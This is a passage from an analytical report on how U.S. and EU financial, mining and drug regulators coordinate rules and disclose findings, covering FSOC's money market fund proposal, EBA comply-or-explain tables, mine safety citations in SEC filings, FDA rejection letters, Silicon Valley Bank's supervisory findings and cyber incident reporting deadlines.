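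In August 2012 Mary Schapiro, chairman of the SEC, which regulates money market funds, dropped a plan for stricter rules because three of the five commissioners would not support it, according to JD Supra's *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform* (2012). Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then urged the Financial Stability Oversight Council to use section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act for the first time, as Reed Smith's *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012) explains. The Council voted unanimously on 13 November to propose reforms. Schapiro was a voting member, so she helped press her own agency to pursue changes that her fellow commissioners had blocked.

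The proposal contained three alternatives, which Schwartz (2012) described the next day in *FSOC Pulls Rank and Issues Its Own Money Fund Reform Proposals*. One would have made share prices float with the value of the funds' assets. Another would have kept the $1 price but required a buffer against losses and a delay before investors could withdraw the last part of their money. The third would have combined a larger buffer with other protections.

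The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) gave the public until 18 January 2013 to comment. The Council extended the deadline by four weeks at the request of the SEC's chairman, partly to give people time to consider a new SEC staff study, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Extends Comment Period for Proposed Recommendations* (2013). Lawyers for Federated Investors (2013), a large manager of money market funds, called the Council's use of section 120 arbitrary.

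The Council never issued a final recommendation. The SEC voted unanimously in June 2013 to propose its own rules (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell discusses Money Market Fund Reform*). The proposal drew more than 1,400 comment letters (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms*, 2014). The SEC adopted the rules in July 2014 by three votes to two, with Commissioners Piwowar and Stein dissenting (Goodwin, *Money Market Fund Reform*, 2014).

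The final rules required a floating price only for certain institutional funds. They also let many funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals in a panic, which was not one of the Council's three alternatives. The Council responded that it "looks forward to more fully examining" the rule. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reform Rules* interpreted this as less than a full endorsement.

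The Council never issued a final recommendation, so the 90 days never started, and the SEC never had to adopt the Council's standard or explain a refusal. The case therefore cannot show whether the duty works, though the threat of it may have moved the SEC. The SEC could not agree in August 2012, the Council acted in November, and by the following June the SEC was unanimous. New appointments do not explain the shift, because only the chairman was new, and the three commissioners who had blocked Schapiro all voted for the new proposal.

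But SEC staff had answered those three commissioners' questions in their study, and the new proposal dropped the buffer that the industry disliked. Either the study or the change could have won them over. The Council's threat probably made the SEC move faster, since the commissioners had good reason to write the rule before someone else did. It had less influence on the rule's content. The SEC's alternative was also not obviously better. In March 2020 the prospect of suspended withdrawals seems to have encouraged some investors to leave early, and in 2023 the SEC abolished the funds' power to suspend them.

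### How European regulators answer guidelines

In 2010, the European Union created three supervisory authorities: the European Banking Authority (EBA), one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets. They issue guidelines on how national regulators should apply EU law. Article 16 of the EBA's founding regulation requires national regulators to "make every effort to comply" with its guidelines. Each regulator has two months to tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to, and must give reasons if not. The EBA must publish any refusal but decides case by case whether to publish the reasons.

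The two months start once the EBA has published a guideline in all the EU's official languages, according to its compliance page. Under the standard wording of the European Supervisory Authorities' joint guidelines, a regulator that does not answer in time counts as non-compliant, but Section 12(i) has no such default.

The EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2016, updated April 2021) records whether the 27 member states said they comply with its guidelines on bankers' pay. Eighteen answered yes, two said they intended to comply, and seven answered no, including the three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy.

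| Country | What its regulator declined to follow | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Ban on share-linked pay at listed banks; part of the severance rules | Danish law followed the official Danish wording of the EU directive |
| Germany | Ban on share-linked pay at listed banks | The EU was likely to drop the ban |
| France | 19 paragraphs, on smaller banks, deferred bonuses and other matters | The EBA had added duties beyond the directive |
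| Italy | Parts of the rules on bonus limits and long-term bonuses; the share-linked ban | Other states already exempted some staff; the rule on long-term bonuses was too restrictive |
| Luxembourg | Narrow limits on exemptions from the pay rules | The directive allowed rules to vary with a firm's size and complexity |
| Slovakia | All or parts of the guidelines | The EBA had strayed into labour law |
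| Sweden | Recovery of bonuses already paid, among other rules | Swedish law did not permit it |

These refusals vary widely in scope. The German regulator accepted nearly everything but rejected a ban on listed banks paying bonuses in instruments that track the share price instead of in actual shares. It saw "not any notable prudential benefit while costs for the companies are obvious". Denmark, France and Italy rejected the same paragraph. In 2015 the EBA had advised changing the law to allow such instruments, so these four countries were refusing to enforce a restriction that the EBA thought unnecessary.

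Italy's explanation is the most troubling for the theory that publication will make regulators embarrassed to stand apart, because Italy gave other countries' departures from a rule as a reason to stop following it. It had applied the EU limit on bonuses to certain staff of asset managers owned by banks. In 2018 it exempted them, saying that other states did not apply the limit to such staff and that it wanted "to remove the current uneven playing field".

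There were also seven refusers in October 2016, according to the National Law Review's *Seven EU Member States Opt Out of EBA Guidelines on Sound Remuneration* (2016). By 2021 the United Kingdom had left the EU and Finland had agreed to comply, but Italy and Luxembourg had joined the refusers, so publication had produced little convergence. The EU then changed the underlying law in the direction that several refusers wanted, and the EBA replaced its guidelines. Luxembourg applied the new version in January 2022, according to Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *CSSF adopts EBA guidelines on sound remuneration*. The refusers' explanations probably had little influence on the new law, since the EBA and the European Commission had criticised the old one before the table appeared.

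The guidelines closest to this report's subject concern what banks must publish about their risks. The EBA's table for them, also called *Guidelines compliance table* (2016), listed only two refusals in March 2021. France rejected one paragraph because it conflicted with an exemption in EU law. Slovakia objected to the standard templates, saying that its banks already had their own systems for publishing the information. The templates did burden those banks, but they were meant to let readers compare one bank with another. Greece was still listed as intending to comply by the end of 2017, so either it was more than three years late or no one had corrected the table.

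### A Slovak insurer and the limits of Article 16

In July 2021 EIOPA recommended that Slovakia's central bank act against an insurer that sold policies in several countries. EIOPA had concluded that the insurer underestimated what it would owe policyholders and therefore held too little capital. In November EIOPA (2021) announced that the central bank had not taken the recommended action.

According to EIOPA's *Questions and answers on the non-compliance of the National Bank of Slovakia*, an Article 16 proceeding closes once EIOPA publishes the regulator's refusal to comply, although EIOPA can keep monitoring the regulator and consider using other powers. An opinion piece by Roche identified the insurer as NOVIS and argued that EIOPA was anxious to extend its powers over insurers that sell across borders.

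EIOPA could also use Article 17 to investigate a national regulator that appeared to have broken binding EU law, and recommend a remedy. If the regulator does not comply, the European Commission can issue a formal opinion requiring action. The Commission issued one to Slovakia's regulator in September 2022, as Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Slovakia’s supervisory authority to take action* reports. Slovakia withdrew NOVIS's licence on 1 June 2023, according to the Central Bank of Hungary's *Národná banka Slovenska has withdrawn the authorisation from NOVIS* (2023). That was 22 months after EIOPA's first recommendation. The sequence does not prove that the formal opinion caused the withdrawal, but it shows how slow the process can be even when a stronger power is available. Article 17 would not help with a guideline that goes beyond binding law, as France said some of the pay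 rules did.

Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute at the time. EIOPA released its recommendation in *Disclosed documents* in November 2024, after a request for public access.

### Rules that two agencies must write together

For some rules, Congress wanted agencies to adopt a single text rather than explain their differences. The Dodd-Frank Act divided the regulation of swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on things like an interest rate or a company's default. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, oversees most swaps, and the SEC oversees those tied to a single company or a small group of securities. The SEC therefore regulates a contract that pays out if one company defaults, while the CFTC regulates a similar contract on a broad index of companies.

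The Act required the two agencies to write the main definitions jointly, in consultation with the Federal Reserve. Both sets of commissioners had to approve the same text, so either agency could hold it up. They had 360 days, until July 2011. In April 2012 they adopted the definitions of the firms that would have to register, and in July 2012, a year late, they adopted the definitions of the products. This also delayed other requirements that depended on the definitions. If the agencies could not agree in time, either could ask the Council to settle the matter, and the Act directed the Council to do so. Many Dodd-Frank rules that one agency wrote alone were also late, so joint drafting was not the only cause of delay.

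The CFTC and the SEC defined terms jointly, but each still wrote its own registration rules, and these took effect years apart. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but the SEC's registration system did not begin operating until late 2021. A bank that sold contracts regulated by both agencies therefore had to register as a dealer with the CFTC almost nine years before it had to register with the SEC.

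### What overlap buys and what it costs

Gersen (2007), in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, treats shared authority as something Congress may choose deliberately. Two agencies that compete over a field have reason to develop expertise in it, and each can give Congress information about the other's work. He uses "underlap" for the opposite problem, in which no agency has authority to handle a matter.

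If one careful reviewer misses 30 per cent of misleading filings, adding a second who works independently and just as carefully would reduce the share missed to 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But if each relaxes because the other is looking, and misses 60 per cent, 36 per cent will get past both, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. The benefit also disappears if both make the same mistakes, for instance because they apply the same incomplete rules, as the FDIC and the SEC did in 2023.

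Overlapping authority can bring in different information and a second review, as when bank examiners and SEC staff both study a bank. But companies may have to report the same thing twice, which became a common complaint about cyberattack reporting, and each agency may leave a difficult problem to the other.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) argues that Congress should often coordinate overlapping agencies instead of merging them, because a merger can move the conflict inside one agency without resolving it. The paper discusses consultation duties, agreements between agencies, joint rules and coordination by the White House. In a prominent example, the transport and environmental regulators completed a joint rule on cars' fuel economy and greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, less than a year after the White House announced the plan. Freeman had worked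 on that policy in the White House, so she was not a detached judge of it. The carmakers also wanted a single national standard. Where regulators lack such industry support and pressure from the president, the swaps definitions may be a better guide to how long joint rules take.

A duty to explain is quicker because neither agency needs the other's consent, but it changes an agency's behaviour only if a poor explanation has consequences for it. If a company gives a weak reason for ignoring a governance code, its shareholders may sell their shares or vote against its directors. A regulator has no shareholders, so if Congress and the press ignore its refusal of a recommendation under section 120, it faces little consequence beyond having to write a letter.

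The prospect of court review can push a regulator to justify rejecting another agency's recommendation. When the federal energy regulator licenses a hydroelectric dam, it must adopt the conditions that fish and wildlife agencies recommend or publish findings that explain why those conditions conflict with the licensing law. A dam owner or conservation group that the licence harms can challenge it in a federal appeals court, so the regulator has to write its reasons knowing that a judge may review them. A financial regulator that rejects a recommendation under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act might produce no licence or rule to challenge, and the section does not expressly let investors sue over the explanation.

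## Regulators' findings and investors in banking, mining and medicine, 2010–2025

Duties to follow or explain keep regulators' rules aligned, but they don't determine who sees a regulator's findings. When a mine inspector, drug reviewer or bank examiner finds a serious problem at a listed company, disclosing it could lower the company's share price. Since 2010, listed mine owners have had to include inspectors' findings in their SEC filings. For a long time, drug companies could choose how much to disclose when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, rejected a drug. Banks are forbidden to reveal their examiners' findings.

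### Mine safety citations in SEC filings

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company that had assured investors about its safety record. After the explosion, investors sued over those assurances under anti-fraud law, and the company that later bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million to settle.

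Congress was then finishing the Dodd-Frank Act, and Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added what became section 1503. He said mining companies did not have to disclose their safety records and so lacked "critical checks and balances". But *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) points out that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had published inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection.

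But the website was hard for investors to use because it listed individual mines, often under the name of an obscure subsidiary. One Wyoming mine appeared under the Bridger Coal Company. The power company PacifiCorp owned two thirds of Bridger, and Berkshire Hathaway owned PacifiCorp through its energy business. A Berkshire shareholder would have had to know this chain of ownership to find the mine's record.

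Section 1503 requires a company that files with the SEC and operates a mine, directly or through a subsidiary, to include its safety record in its annual and quarterly reports (SEC, *Mine Safety Disclosure*, 2011). The record covers serious violations, proposed penalties, deaths and legal cases. The company must also file a Form 8-K when it receives an imminent danger order, which requires miners to leave the affected area until the operator has dealt with the hazard. The law firm Crowell notes that these duties took effect in August 2010, before the SEC's own rule in December 2011.

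Companies must report these items even if they are not material, according to IAS Plus's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Mine Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2012). Berkshire's annual report for 2014 therefore listed 47 serious citations, an imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed penalties at its underground Bridger mine. Penalties that small could hardly affect the value of Berkshire's shares.

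This arrangement let each regulator do the work it knew. MSHA inspectors decided whether a mine was dangerous, and the company copied their findings into its SEC filing. SEC staff did not have to assess roof supports or methane. Similarly, the FDIC's rule on section 8 proceedings did not leave the bank to judge what was material. The main objection is that it is unfair to make a company report citations that it is still contesting and may later overturn.

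### What happened at the mines

Section 1503 applied only to companies that filed with the SEC, so Christensen and colleagues could compare those companies' mines with all others, using MSHA data from 2002 to 2013. Their analysis of citations covered 2,726 mines with SEC-registered owners and 23,533 without.

Because the disaster put pressure on the whole industry, the study compared the registered companies' mines with other mines. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the other mines from the change at the registered companies' mines. If injuries had fallen by 20 per cent at the registered companies' mines and by 7 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the disclosure rule would be a fall of about 13 per cent. The study also adjusted for permanent differences between mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year.

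Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 per cent. Serious injuries fell by 13 per cent in the preferred estimate and by 12 to 16 per cent across the different versions. These were injuries that killed a miner, caused a permanent disability or kept a miner off work for at least a week. The registered companies' mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so a 13 per cent reduction is about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 miners.

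Serious injuries fell by a similar proportion to citations, and because they are harder to hide, this suggests that the fall in citations was not just a result of inspectors becoming more lenient. Inspectors also do not seem to have recorded serious problems as minor to avoid issuing citations that would reach investors, much as earlier research had found restaurant inspectors nudging scores above the threshold for a better grade. Minor citations would then have risen, but they fell too.

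The safety gains probably cost the companies money. Coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1 per cent at the registered companies' mines relative to the others. The researchers assumed that a miner earned $25 an hour and dug four tons of coal an hour, worth $50 a ton, so labour cost an eighth of revenue. On those assumptions, the lost productivity cost about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 0.9 per cent as the fall in productivity. The researchers did not assess whether the extra safety was worth the money.

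Public anger about Upper Big Branch may have pushed listed companies to improve even without section 1503. Christensen and colleagues tested this with an earlier law. After an explosion at the Sago mine in 2006, Congress tightened the safety rules for all mines, and mines owned by listed companies responded in much the same way as privately owned ones. The two groups' citations, injuries and productivity had also not been diverging before 2010. Pairing mines of similar size and type made little difference to the estimates, and the researchers found no sign that listed companies had sold more of their worst mines to private owners.

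That is good evidence, but one earlier disaster can't rule out every other explanation. In April 2010 MSHA also began surprise inspections of mines with poor records, which may have affected the large listed coal companies more than others. The disclosure rule probably did make mines safer, though its exact effect is less certain than a figure like 13 per cent suggests. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also concluded that citations, injuries and productivity had fallen.

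### Why publishing the same facts again made a difference

Before section 1503, investors seem to have ignored MSHA's website. Christensen and colleagues found no measurable change in mine owners' share prices over the five trading days following 551 imminent danger orders from that period. Once companies also had to report the orders on Form 8-K, their shares fell by an average of 0.70 per cent over five trading days, after adjusting for the market. For a $1 billion company, that is a loss of $7 million in value, far more than a year's proposed penalties at the Bridger mine.

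A company's shares fell by about 2 per cent on average over the two days after its first filing, compared with about half a per cent after later filings. One would expect this difference if some investors learned of the problem from the first filing.

Mutual funds also reacted, cutting their holdings in a company by 0.7 per cent more in quarters when it received an imminent danger order than in other quarters, and by a further 0.9 per cent when it also had to file an 8-K. Funds that advertised socially responsible investing seem to have sold much more, but the study found only 46 of them, and the estimates were imprecise.

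The share-price results are weaker than the injury results. Several are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large up to 10 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the companies filed no 8-K over the period, so most never had their share price fall after one.

Managers may have improved safety for other reasons. Chief executives have to certify the quarterly and annual reports that now contain the safety record, which may have led them to pay it more attention. They may also have been ashamed to see their company's violations next to a competitor's. The study could not separate these explanations from the fear of a lower share price, and it warned that the results might not hold for private companies.

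### What drug companies told investors about rejections

When the FDA reviews a drug application and cannot approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Before 2025 the FDA generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Investors usually learned about a rejection only if the company disclosed it.

FDA researchers had access to the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs, so they could check what companies said about them. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first sent such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided each letter and any press release about it into separate statements, sorted these into 64 categories, and checked which of the FDA's statements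 the company had repeated.

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. For another 13, the press release matched nothing in the letter. The companies mentioned 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or 14 per cent. They did only slightly better on the subjects that mattered most to patients, mentioning 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of 150 about safety.

Some of the omissions were serious. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial for safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and in 13 of those cases the company did not tell the public. In seven letters the FDA reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its press release.

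Karst and Torrente, two lawyers at a firm that advises drug companies, criticised the study soon after it appeared. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), they objected that the researchers had not asked which of the 687 reasons were material, or how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. They also considered the study an advocacy piece, because its authors worked for an agency that had wanted to publish the letters for years.

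They were right that 14 per cent is a poor measure of how badly companies misled investors. The figure gives a small problem with a drug's label the same weight as a finding that patients died. A large company with dozens of products might reasonably decide that one rejection would not interest its shareholders. But a new trial can delay a drug by years, which will almost certainly be material to a small company with one product. The omissions about new trials and deaths therefore matter more than the 14 per cent figure.

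According to Karst and Torrente, companies mentioned 33 of the letters in both SEC filings and press releases. Only seven of those filings gave more information about the letter than the press release did.

Anti-fraud law covers some of these omissions. In March 2016 the SEC accused AVEO Pharmaceuticals of telling investors that the FDA had concerns about its kidney cancer drug but not that FDA staff had recommended another trial. AVEO paid $4 million to settle. That month, however, a federal appeals court ruled against investors who had sued Sanofi, a French drug company, for not disclosing the FDA's doubts about the design of its trials for a multiple sclerosis drug. The court held that a company could express optimism about approval without disclosing every fact that pointed the other way. So a company that discusses its dealings with the FDA may have to mention a major demand, but it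 can leave out much else.

Companies said even less about setbacks earlier in the application process. The FDA can send a refuse-to-file letter when an application is too incomplete or deficient to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) and found that companies had publicly disclosed only 16. The FDA gave 644 reasons for its refusals, most of them scientific problems rather than paperwork, and companies had disclosed 35. Like Lurie's team, the researchers worked at the FDA, and neither study could show how much each omission mattered to investors.

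### The FDA begins publishing its letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing complete response letters, but the agency did not act on the idea. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner who had supported it, said after leaving office that the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential details. His explanation appears in *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the president of a group that favours publication.

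On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters. It justified this partly by citing the 2015 study, saying that companies had left out 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. The release gave investors little new information. Wicks and Butler (2025) noted in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that all the letters concerned drugs the FDA had since approved, and that most were already in its public files.

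The FDA made a larger change on 4 September, when it published 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) called this the first time the public could see such letters. The FDA also promised to release new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets and other confidential commercial information removed. It said this would help ensure that companies gave shareholders complete information.

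Investors welcomed the policy. BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* quotes analysts who said it had changed how companies announced rejections. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said it gave "guardrails" to small companies with inexperienced managers. That is plausible, because a company is less likely to describe a rejection as a formality if anyone can read the letter a few days later. But analysts benefit from the policy, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 comparison to see whether announcements have become more complete.

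Drug companies objected that the FDA was moving too fast. Capricor Therapeutics, whose letter was among the 89, said it had received no warning and that the FDA had misread its trial data. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer. It complained that some letters had revealed confidential information useful to competitors, and asked for ten days' notice before publication so a company could object.

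Publishing a letter about an application that the company has not announced may break the FDA's own regulations, which treat even the existence of an unapproved application as confidential. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said publishing certain letters was "just not legal", as quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). The FDA has proposed changing the regulations and has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish.

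The FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters in April 2026, after the petition (Fierce Biotech, *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). In July, days after confirming the pause, it released 14 more (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, 2026). By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

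Congress put the mining rule in a statute, so neither MSHA nor the SEC can suspend it after a complaint. The FDA's policy depended on its commissioner, Marty Makary, who left in May 2026. While it lasts, though, the policy gives investors the regulator's reasons in its own words, unlike the mining rule. It also covers private companies, which the mining rule generally does not.

### What bank examiners find

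Bank examiners write down the problems they find, and the bank has to fix them. The Federal Reserve calls a less urgent finding a "matter requiring attention" and an urgent one a "matter requiring immediate attention". Examiners also rate the bank's condition and management. The findings, ratings, examination report and bank's replies are all confidential supervisory information.

Bank supervisors' regulations treat examination findings as government property, so a bank needs permission to publish them. In 2005, after some insurers that cover directors against lawsuits had asked banks for their ratings, the agencies warned banks not to share them. The Freedom of Information Act generally requires agencies to release government records, but it exempts examination reports. Shareholders who sue a bank can ask a judge for examiners' opinions, but they have to show that their need outweighs the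 agency's interest in secrecy.

The secrecy has limits, since supervisors must generally publish formal enforcement orders, and a bank can tell investors about the underlying problem as long as it does not reveal what examiners said about it. For example, it can say that its cash would run out quickly if depositors left. But a bank has little reason to volunteer this, and investors cannot tell whether its supervisor has been more worried than its annual report suggests.

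### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

After Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve published findings that it usually keeps secret. In April it released *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the report of an inquiry led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with many of the examiners' letters.

The review disclosed that the bank and its holding company had 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, two of them urgent. In May 2022 they issued three urgent findings about its board, risk management and internal audit, and in November 2022 they added one about its interest-rate modelling.

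In August 2022 supervisors had also rated the holding company's governance and controls deficient. They had begun preparing an informal enforcement agreement but had not completed it when the bank failed seven months later. Investors learned about the findings only after the failure, first from press reports in mid-March and then from Barr's testimony to the Senate on 28 March, a month before the review came out.

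If section 1503 had a counterpart for banks, SVB Financial would have had to list its 31 open findings in the annual report it filed in February 2023. Investors would also have needed figures for other banks to know that 31 was unusually high. MSHA's database lets anyone make that comparison between mines.

It is unclear whether investors would have reacted. The same annual report showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its total equity, and few investors seem to have understood the danger. But they would have learned from the examiners' findings, as they could not from the accounts, that people who had looked inside the bank doubted its ability to manage those risks.

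Publishing the ratings might have done more harm than good. When the bank failed, supervisors still rated its management of interest-rate risk satisfactory, although they had been planning to lower that rating. An investor who relied on it would have been reassured about one of the main causes of the failure. The individual findings were a better guide than the ratings, but Barr's review concluded that supervisors themselves had not appreciated how serious the bank's weaknesses were, and had moved too slowly when they did find problems.

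### The argument for keeping examinations secret

Supervisors give two main reasons for secrecy. The first is that it helps bankers and examiners to be candid. Examiners rely on bankers to explain their plans and doubts, and bankers may say less if they think shareholders' lawyers will read a record of it. Examiners may also write more cautiously if harsh criticism could move the bank's share price. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1992, when shareholders suing a bank sought examination records. It described supervision as a continuing exchange between bank and examiner that depends on good communication.

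Publicity could make bankers less open with examiners, although they do not cooperate merely out of goodwill. Examiners can demand the bank's records, and lying to them is a crime. The mining study also found no clear sign that inspectors became more lenient once their serious citations reached investors. But mine inspectors mostly look for physical hazards and breaches of specific rules, whereas a bank examiner may need to know what a manager privately thinks about a loan. Fear of publicity would probably do more harm to that conversation than to a mine inspection.

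The other reason is the danger of a run, the same fear officials raised with GAO about auditors' public warnings. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer publicly questioned, in a letter he released, whether IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, could survive. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 days, and regulators closed the bank in July. Its supervisor blamed Schumer, but the Treasury's inspector general later attributed the failure mainly to IndyMac's risky lending. The letter therefore probably brought forward a failure that was already likely.

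Keeping examiners' findings secret did not prevent a run on Silicon Valley Bank. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. If they had read the findings a year earlier, they might have left just as quickly, but the bank would have had more time to raise capital, and its share price was still high in early 2022.

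The best evidence that supervisors can publish bad news safely comes from the stress test results that the Federal Reserve announced in May 2009. The tests estimated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a deeper recession, and the Federal Reserve named ten that together needed about $75 billion more capital. No run followed, and most of the ten raised the money from private investors. However, the Treasury had promised to provide capital to any that could not, so depositors had less reason to panic than they would after an ordinary examination.

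As a compromise, regulators could publish a finding only if the bank had not fixed it after a set period, such as a year. Examiners and bankers could still talk privately about new problems, and managers would have a reason to fix them before the deadline. Some of Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings were more than a year old when it failed. However, an approaching deadline could be dangerous if depositors heard that a bank was about to miss it.

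A run is a much greater risk at a bank than at a mining or drug company, because a bank has to pay its depositors from its own money. When a mining company's shareholders sell after a bad inspection, they sell to other investors, and the company keeps its cash. The argument about candour applies to any regulator that relies on frank conversations with companies, because companies could be less frank if the regulator publishes those conversations.

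## Cyber incident reporting and the attempts to align it, 2021–2026

A company usually learns of a cyberattack before its regulators do, and several of them may want to be told. In mining, banking and drug regulation, by contrast, the regulator usually finds the problem and then has to decide who else may know. Between 2021 and 2023, American authorities created three duties to report cyberattacks, and one attack can trigger all three. Bank supervisors wanted early warning of trouble at a bank, Congress wanted the government's cyber defenders to see attacks across the economy, and the SEC wanted investors to learn what an attack might cost. The new AI laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents, and proposals to add an AI item to Form 8-K borrow from the SEC's cyber rule.

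### Three deadlines for one attack

In November 2021 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC gave banks 36 hours to notify their federal supervisor after determining that a computer failure or attack had seriously disrupted their business, or was reasonably likely to disrupt it. A phone call or an email is enough, and the supervisor keeps the notification confidential.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It covers companies in 16 sectors, including energy, health care, finance and information technology, so large AI developers may well fall under it. Covered companies will have to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to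 report a ransom payment (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). CISA has to issue a final rule before these duties take effect.

The SEC adopted its rule in July 2023, adding Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. Item 1.05 requires a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

| | Bank supervisors' rule | CIRCIA | SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 |
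|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the bank determines that a serious incident has occurred | When the company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | When the company decides that the incident is material |
| Deadline | 36 hours | 72 hours (24 hours for a ransom payment) | Four business days |
| Recipient | The bank's federal supervisor | CISA | Investors, through a public filing |
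| Public? | No | Only in anonymised form | Yes |
| Companies had to comply from | May 2022 | Not yet in force in November 2026 | December 2023 |

A listed bank could have to describe the same cyberattack three times in ten days. Suppose it discovers at noon on a Monday that attackers have shut down its payment system, and sees at once that the attack is serious. It must tell its supervisor by the end of Tuesday. Under CIRCIA it would also have to tell CISA by noon on Thursday. If it decided on Friday that the attack was material, its Form 8-K would be due the following Thursday.

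The SEC's deadline is the easiest for a company to influence, because it runs from the company's own decision. The SEC (2023) therefore requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay". A company may not, for example, postpone a board committee's meeting to gain time, or rewrite its internal procedures so that serious incidents reach senior managers later. It also may not wait to learn the full extent of an attack if it already knows that intruders took large amounts of important data.

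Some commenters wanted a numerical trigger, such as losses above a set percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because damage to a company's reputation can be material even if nobody can quantify it. It added that a theft of information may be material because it harms customers or other individuals, but only if that harm affects the company enough. The same limit applies to a weapon finding under *Basic*.

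### The government's inventory in 2023

CIRCIA also created a council of federal agencies, including the SEC, to coordinate their incident reporting rules. The Department of Homeland Security published the council's findings in September 2023. According to *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023), the leaders of 33 departments and agencies contributed.

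The council identified 52 federal reporting requirements, including proposed ones (the law firm Wiley, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2023). About 45 were in force, and 22 agencies administered them. The count left out state requirements, although every state has laws on notifying people whose data has been stolen. Rob Silvers, the department official who chaired the council, said agencies should get the information they need without burdening companies with duplicate reports while they respond to an attack (MeriTalk).

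The council recommended a common definition of a reportable incident and a common deadline of 72 hours. Agencies could set a shorter deadline for attacks that threatened essential services and a longer one for thefts of personal data that did not disrupt a company's operations. The council also proposed a common form and a way to update early reports, and asked agencies to consider delaying public notices that could endanger security or an investigation. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the council proposed a single portal to replace agencies' separate contact points.

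These were sensible ideas, but the council could not make anyone adopt them, so an agency that disliked the common definition could keep its own. Congress had said that the council's work gave no agency new regulatory power, and it had not required agencies to follow the recommendations or explain why not, as section 12(i) and section 120 do. The timing did not help either, since the SEC had adopted its rule about eight weeks before the council reported.

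### CIRCIA's exception for reports already made

CIRCIA has a deference clause that could reduce some of the duplication. A company does not have to report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency "substantially similar" information within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only if CISA and that agency have an agreement and a working system for sharing the reports.

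CISA decides which agencies' rules are close enough to CIRCIA's for the exception to apply. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, the other agency's deadline would have to be early enough for the report to reach CISA by CIRCIA's deadline. CISA would publish its agreements with other agencies so a company could check whether one covered it before relying on the exception.

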